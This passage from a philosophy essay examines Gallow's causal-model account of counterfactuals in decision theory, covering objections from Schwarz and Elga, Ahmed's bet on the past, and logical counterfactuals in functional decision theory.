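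Schwarz grants that this condition would help, but finds it strange. A world with a miracle plausibly has a different causal structure from ours, so it isn't clear why a model of our world should have to be correct there too. But Gallow had a separate reason for introducing the condition in 2016, which was to let us change one variable in a model, then change others, and still rely on the remaining equations.

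If the later paper's conditions are too weak, the models of the two bets must also pass the stronger test. Neither paper repeats the proofs under that test, nor does the exchange with Schwarz. The theorems in the 2016 paper concern repeated interventions in general, not miracles or initial conditions. In a footnote to a June 2021 draft, Gallow acknowledged that his simplified account didn't deal adequately with this issue, but set it aside as irrelevant to his aims. He left the footnote out of the published version.

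The existing proofs don't carry over automatically. The proof about miracles on Lewis's way of selecting worlds relies on the starting world containing no miracle. After one supposition, we may be in a world that does contain one, and the worlds not too different from it may all contain one too, in which case the contradiction no longer follows. Your choice may still have no influence on M in such worlds, but showing this would take a different argument.

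### A bet on the laws and the past together

Gallow considers a third decision that combines the first two. You are certain of determinism, that there are never any miracles, and that the initial conditions were *c*. The payoffs are:

| | No miracle, and initial conditions *c* | A miracle, or different initial conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet *a* | $10 | $0 |
| Bet *b* | $1 | $11 |

If choosing differently would have meant either a miracle or different initial conditions, CDT recommends *b*, for the same reason as before. If the laws and the initial conditions would both have stayed the same, it recommends *a*. Gallow's theory doesn't settle which is the case, so CDT makes no recommendation.

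Gallow denies that this is a counterexample to CDT. He argues that it is unclear what CDT recommends, but also unclear what you should do. Suppose you watch someone take *a* and win $10. You might think that they gained $9 by not taking *b*, which would have paid $1. But they could not have taken *b* with the same laws and the same past, so you might also think that *b* would have paid $11 and that they lost a dollar. Gallow is inclined towards both thoughts. He adds that however we settle the matter, CDT will recommend whichever bet is objectively best.

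This is hard to reconcile with our confidence about the first two bets. There, *a* seemed obviously right because you were certain that *a* would pay $10 and *b* would pay $1, and you are just as certain here. In reply, Gallow counts something as under your control if one choice you could have made would have made it true and another would have made it false. He agrees that you should clearly take *a* if you have no control over whether the laws hold and the initial conditions were *c*. But he isn't sure that you lack control over this combination, even though you control neither part on its own.

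The opposite view relies on agglomeration, the principle that if P and Q are each outside your control, so is "P and Q". Peter van Inwagen used it to argue that determinism rules out free will. He reasoned that we control neither the distant past nor the laws, so we don't control the two together, or anything they jointly necessitate, including our own acts.

Gallow rejects agglomeration because of a counterexample that Thomas McKay and David Johnson published in 1996. In the example, you could have flipped a coin but didn't, so it landed neither heads nor tails. Whether it lands heads is outside your control, because no choice of yours would have made it land heads. If you had flipped it, it might have landed tails. The same goes for whether it lands tails. But "it doesn't land heads and it doesn't land tails" is under your control, because flipping the coin would have made it false.

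The example depends on rejecting conditional excluded middle, the principle that either P □→ Q or P □→ not-Q is always true. If the principle holds, there is a fact about how the coin would have landed, and you could have brought about that result by flipping it. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that the example also depends on a particular reading of "no choice about". The example was meant to refute β, a rule in van Inwagen's argument, but the paper shows that β is valid on Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals. Gallow assumes conditional excluded middle when he introduces the first two bets, but only for simplicity, so he can consistently reject it here.

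A bigger difficulty is that the coin isn't much like the laws and the past. It is not true that, if you had flipped it, it would still have failed to land heads, or that it would still have failed to land tails. But according to Gallow, the laws would still have held and the initial conditions would still have been *c*. A defender of *a* needs only a narrower principle, that if P and Q would each still have been true whatever you did, then "P and Q" would still have been true too. The coin is no counterexample to this principle, and Gallow has to reject it because of his semantics.

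### Adding bets and combining models

Schwarz turns the same gap into a puzzle about two deals that are each worth accepting. In a version with simple stakes, two tickets cost 60 cents each. One pays $1 if there is no miracle, the other pays $1 if the initial conditions were *c*, and each pays nothing otherwise. You are certain that both will pay, and Gallow's models imply that buying a ticket wouldn't change this. So you should buy each of them, for a profit of 40 cents apiece.

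Now suppose someone sells the two tickets as a bundle for $1.20. The bundle pays $2 if there is no miracle and the initial conditions were *c*, $1 if only one of these is true, and nothing if neither is. You gain 80 cents if it would pay $2, but lose 20 cents if it would pay only $1. Which would happen depends on the laws and the past together, so Gallow's theory gives no verdict, even though the bundle is the same two tickets at the same total price.

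Gallow calls this a nice argument for agglomeration and says he remains undecided. He replies that it can be rational to bet on X and rational to bet on Y, but not rational to bet on "X and Y". Suppose you take a bet by flipping a coin. It may be reasonable to pay 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the coin doesn't land heads, or for one that pays $1 if it doesn't land tails, but it isn't reasonable to bet that it will land neither.

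But Schwarz's third deal pays the sum of two bets, so unlike a bet on "X and Y", it still pays $1 if only one of them wins. The matching deal for the coin would combine the two 50-cent bets. It would cost $1 and always pay $1, because exactly one bet would win, so it is as good as the two bets separately. Gallow's example therefore doesn't solve the puzzle, which comes directly from giving up closure. Without closure, we can't conclude that the two tickets together would pay $2 from the fact that the first would pay $1 and the second would pay $1.

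Schwarz also argues that two correct models of parts of the world's causal structure should fit into a larger correct model. Gallow replies that this would require models with overlapping variables, which need more complicated tools than we have now. He thinks those tools would be worth developing, and adds that we could always represent the whole structure by the set of all correct models.

Schwarz responds that Gallow should hope such a project fails. Suppose we had a model containing your choice, M, C and your winnings, along with a method for changing your choice. Choosing differently is incompatible with M = 0 and C = 1, so the result would have to include a miracle, a changed past or an impossible combination of values. Other philosophers have defended each of these options, and Gallow's proposal was meant to avoid all three.

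Gallow's truth conditions make this problem more serious, because a single correct model is enough to make a counterfactual true or false. If a larger correct model implied that there would have been a miracle, the smaller model would make the no-miracle conditional true and the larger one would make it false. The same would happen to the same-past conditional if the larger model changed the past. To add such a model to his theory, Gallow would therefore have to say that one of the smaller models was incorrect and give up the conditional it supports.

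## Does it give causal decision theory the right kind of supposition?

Gallow holds the laws fixed in one model and the past fixed in another. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that no single way of supposing an act can do both if it always yields coherent probabilities. So if Gallow's proposal works, it must give causal decision theory something other than an ordinary supposition.

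### Elga's theorem

A supposition function turns your probabilities into new ones on the supposition that you do a given act. Elga requires only that the result be a probability function and that it give the act probability 1. A decision theory is suppositional if it values each option by its expected outcome under these new probabilities. The standard versions of CDT are suppositional, and so is its main rival, evidential decision theory, which conditionalizes on the act and so treats it as evidence.

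Elga describes two decisions in which you have the same probabilities. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are exceptionless laws. Your evidence favours D, so you give it a probability above 1/2. You can raise your hand or keep it down. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand. H is only about 1900, so it could be true even if D were false.

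- **Betting on the laws.** Raising your hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. You get 1 unit of value if you are right and nothing if you are wrong.
- **Newcomb on the past.** You get M units if H is true, and a further T units if you keep your hand down. M and T can be any positive amounts.

In the first case you should surely raise your hand. In the second, H is like the million in Newcomb's problem. It was settled long ago, and keeping your hand down earns an extra T either way. So anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has some reason to keep their hand down here.

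The table gives names to the new probabilities. Each row adds up to 1.

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supposing you raise your hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

The two zeros follow from determinism. If D is true, you raise your hand if and only if H is true.

On a suppositional theory, you should raise your hand in the first case only if D is more probable on the supposition that you raise it than not-D is on the supposition that you don't. So *a* > *d* + *f*. You should keep it down in the second case only if M(*a* + *b*) < M*d* + T. This has to hold however small T is compared with M, so *a* + *b* can't exceed *d*. Together, these give *d* + *f* < *a* ≤ *d* − *b*, so *b* + *f* is negative. Probabilities can't be negative, so no suppositional theory gives both verdicts.

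The proof covers even theories that nobody has thought of yet, but it is easy to see where the familiar ones fail. Suppose you are certain of D and think you will raise your hand with probability *p*. On Lewis's view, a different choice would have required a miracle, so *a* and *d* both equal *p*, while *b* and *f* are 0. CDT then assigns the two options equal value in *Betting on the laws*, although you are certain of D. On Dorr's view, the past would have fitted your choice, so *a* and *e* are both 1. CDT then gives the right answer in *Betting on the laws*, but in *Newcomb on the past* it recommends raising your hand whenever M is greater than T.

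Elga also has a shorter proof that H and D can't both be independent of your choice, meaning that supposing either act doesn't change their probabilities. When you suppose that you raise your hand, D can be true only if H is, so H must be at least as probable as D. When you suppose that you keep it down, D can be true only if H is false, so not-H must be at least as probable as D. The probabilities of H and not-H add up to 1, so D can't be more probable than 1/2, but your evidence made it more probable than that.

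### Certainties that do not add up

Gallow avoids the theorem because his counterfactuals don't fill in the table. E1 rules out any single model that contains D, H and your choice, so he never has to say how probable "H and D" is on the supposition that you keep your hand down.

There is a stronger conclusion to draw, although Gallow doesn't draw it. Return to his own bets and suppose you are certain that you will take *a*, that there is no miracle and that the initial conditions were *c*. On his semantics, you should be certain of each of these:

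- If you took *b*, you would take *b*.
- If you took *b*, there would be no miracle.
- If you took *b*, the initial conditions would be *c*.

On the supposition that *b*, each of the three consequents has probability 1, but determinism rules out all three being true. The probabilities of three propositions that can't all be true add up to at most 2, and here they add up to 3. Gallow's supposition is therefore not a probability function. Leaving the conjunction of the consequents without a value doesn't help, because no value for it would be coherent.

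Elga's theorem shows that a causalist who wants both verdicts must depart somehow from ordinary supposition, so the mere fact that Gallow does so is not an objection to his view. He also has a reason for his departure, since he can point to the causal models and explain why each holds fixed what it does. Within each model, the weights in CDT's formula add up to 1 and the calculation is normal.

The problem appears when you describe the outcomes more finely. You can calculate the value of *b* if you care only about miracles, or only about the initial conditions. If you care about both, you need the probabilities of their combinations, which Gallow's theory doesn't provide. This is why it gives a value for each of Schwarz's tickets but not for the bundle. It also means that Gallow can't use his semantics with every version of CDT. James Joyce's version starts from a probability function for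 each act, which Gallow's counterfactuals can't provide in these cases. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow assumes at one step that A □→ C and A □→ D imply A □→ (C and D). This is an instance of closure, so he can't take that step on the semantics he defends elsewhere.

Gallow's newer counterexample to agglomeration doesn't remove the difficulty. You can send two photons towards a filter in either of two entangled states. Whichever you choose, each photon has a 50% chance of getting through, but the chance that both get through is 41% in one state and 9% in the other. So you control the conjunction, even though you can't change the chance of either conjunct. This is a better example than the unflipped coin, but an ordinary probability function can describe it. Like the coin example, it also doesn't involve two facts that would each hold whatever you did.

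Elga briefly considers a theory that uses different supposition functions for different decisions, holding the laws fixed in one case and the past fixed in the other. Gallow's proposal comes close to this in practice. Elga worried that nobody had said which function to use in general, particularly when a decision combines the two cases. Gallow answers the general question but not the one about combined cases.

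### Ahmed's original bet

Gallow's *Betting on the past* changes an important detail of Ahmed's case. In McNamara's statement of the original, you are almost certain of a deterministic law L. Here H is a proposition about the distant past. Together with L, H determines that you take the first bet, and not-H determines that you take the second.

| | H | Not H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First bet | $1 | −$10 |
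| Second bet | $10 | −$1 |

You are almost certain to win a dollar if you take the first bet and to lose one if you take the second. Ahmed concludes that you should take the first, and McNamara agrees. Boris Kment compares the second to betting that you won't take that very bet.

But if H would have been the same whatever you did, the first bet is worth 11*q* − 10 dollars and the second 11*q* − 1, where *q* is the probability of H, so the second is better by $9. In Gallow's version you knew that the initial conditions were *c*, so the same-past conditional, which holds them fixed, led CDT to the sensible choice. Here you don't know which past you have, and holding it fixed leads CDT to the choice that Ahmed calls irrational.

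A causalist can accept this. The reasoning is the same as for taking both boxes, and Elga thinks it is hard to endorse it there and reject it here. But in an ordinary Newcomb problem the predictor could have made a mistake, so you might find the million and take the extra thousand, whereas winning $10 from the second bet would require L to be false. McNamara thinks the cases differ in important ways, and it is at least odd to choose a bet for a prize you are almost certain nobody in your position could collect.

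Whether Gallow's theory holds H fixed is also less clear than it first appears. He showed that selecting worlds as Lewis does or as Dorr does makes no difference for the exact initial conditions *c*, but it does make a difference for H. If we select worlds as Lewis does, they share our distant past, so H stays the same and CDT recommends the second bet. If we select them as Dorr does, they all obey L, so H is true in every world where you take the first bet and false in every world where you take the second. H then depends on your choice by a fixed rule, which qualifies as influence under Gallow's conditions.

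The proof about *c* doesn't carry over to H. It relied on worlds where you take the same bet but the initial conditions differ slightly from *c*. H is still true in those worlds, because it covers every past that would lead you to the first bet. The rule also works in reverse, from H to your choice, so Gallow's conditions would accept an equation in either direction. One model implies that H would have been different if you had chosen differently, and the other implies that it would have been the same. To reach Elga's verdict in *Newcomb on the past*, Gallow needs either Lewis's way of selecting worlds or a stricter limit on variables.

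### Hedden's counterfactual decision theory

Brian Hedden argues that we should judge acts by what would happen if we did them, and that this makes counterfactual decision theory better than CDT. Gallow replies that counterfactual decision theory is a version of CDT. In one of Hedden's examples, a rock is already on its way to a window you want broken. If you throw your own rock, it will deflect the first one and break the window itself, but throwing takes some effort. Your throw would cause the window to break but make no difference to whether it breaks. According to Gallow, CDT has always been about what your acts make a difference to, so it also tells you not to throw.

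Hedden's example about determinism has the same payoffs as Ahmed's bet but uses a slightly different proposition. Hedden's proposition, Q, is that the initial state of the universe and the laws, whatever they are, entail that you take the first bet. Hedden argues that CDT must prefer the second bet, because it pays more whether or not Q is true and you control neither the initial state nor the laws. Gallow points out that you can't take the second bet if Q is true, so there is no outcome to compare in that case. Ahmed's proposition concerns the actual laws, and a miracle could have let you take the second bet while that proposition was true.

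CDT's recommendation then depends on the counterfactuals. If the past would have fitted your choice, the first bet would win a dollar and the second would lose one, so you should take the first. With Lewis's counterfactuals, the answer depends on your probability *p* that you will take the first bet. The first bet is worth 11*p* − 10 dollars and the second −1, so the first is better only if *p* is above 9/11. Gallow doesn't think this is a problem, because if you are confident that you will take the second bet and that you can't affect the payoffs, you are also confident that it pays $9 more than the first would.

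Gallow doesn't apply his own semantics to Hedden's bet. E1 seems to rule out modelling it as he models the others, because Q and your choice are not distinct.

### Other ways out

McNamara keeps the standard kind of semantics and lets context determine which similarities count. A decision raises a question, such as whether L is true, and we hold the answer fixed when evaluating the relevant counterfactuals. In *Betting on the laws* this gives the obvious verdict. Ahmed's bet on the past raises two competing questions, one about H and one about L, and we can't hold both answers fixed while considering each bet. McNamara therefore holds neither fixed, so his version of CDT agrees with evidential decision theory and recommends the first bet. This matches the intuition about Ahmed's bet, but only by giving up the causal reasoning that would favour the second bet.

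Kment changes the decision rule. As Elga describes the new rule, you evaluate each option assuming it is compatible with every truth outside your causal influence. If L is one of those truths, you evaluate the first bet assuming H and the second assuming not-H, so you compare winning a dollar with losing one. Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson similarly exclude combinations of acts and causal hypotheses that conflict with the laws. They don't intend this rule by itself to deal with *Betting on the laws*, and they combine it with other strategies.

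Joyce doubts that Ahmed's case is a proper Newcomb problem. The argument for taking both boxes needs a set of possible states, each compatible with every option, and Joyce argues that this case doesn't provide one. Elga notes that Joyce considers only one way of dividing up the states, but he thinks his own shorter proof makes it unlikely that another would do better. That proof gives the agent the same probabilities in both of Elga's cases. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Melissa Fusco gets around this assumption by appealing to decision dependence, which means that CDT's ranking of your options can change with how likely you think you are to take each.

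### Supposing that a program gives a different output

All these replies concern acts that are possible in themselves. You could have taken *b*, even if the actual laws and past together rule it out. Some work on decision theory for artificial agents requires supposing things that are impossible in themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), propose that an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of the mathematical function that its decision procedure computes. If the function returns one answer, it is mathematically impossible for it to return another. A claim about what would follow if it did is called a logical counterfactual.

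Imagine two machines in separate rooms running the same deterministic program on the same input. Each can press *keep*, which earns its owner $1, or *give*, which earns the other machine's owner $10. In fact, the program makes both press *keep*, so each owner gets $1.

On Gallow's approach, we suppose that the first machine presses *give*, which it could do by malfunctioning. If nothing connects the two rooms, its choice doesn't influence the second machine, which still presses *keep*. The first owner would have got nothing, so CDT recommends *keep*. Functional decision theory holds fixed that both machines run the program correctly and supposes that the program outputs *give*. Both machines then press *give*, and each owner gets $10.

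Gallow's semantics appears unable to express the second supposition. E1 excludes a variable for the program's output, because one of its values would be impossible. There are no worlds where the program outputs *give*, so there are none to select and test an equation against. E1 also rules out a question about the first supposition, namely whether the machine would have malfunctioned if it had pressed *give*, because "The machine runs the program correctly" already necessitates that it presses *keep*. Gallow faced a similar problem with the laws and the past, except that there it took the two together to rule out the act.

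One option is to allow impossible worlds. Elga mentions this as a way of rejecting suppositional decision theory, but warns that it gives up fairly basic assumptions and would need new foundations. We would have to say which mathematical facts change when the program's output changes, and we can't use similarity between possible worlds to decide this.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer a general method for doing this. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), also treat it as an open problem and explain why the obvious approach fails. Suppose an agent that knows its own program can take $5 or $10. If it can prove that it will take the $5, it can also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", because in ordinary logic any conditional with a false antecedent is true. The agent might then take the $5 because of that proof. Gallow's models would avoid this mistake by treating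 the choice as a physical event and working out its effects. But they wouldn't determine what else would change if the program itself had a different output.
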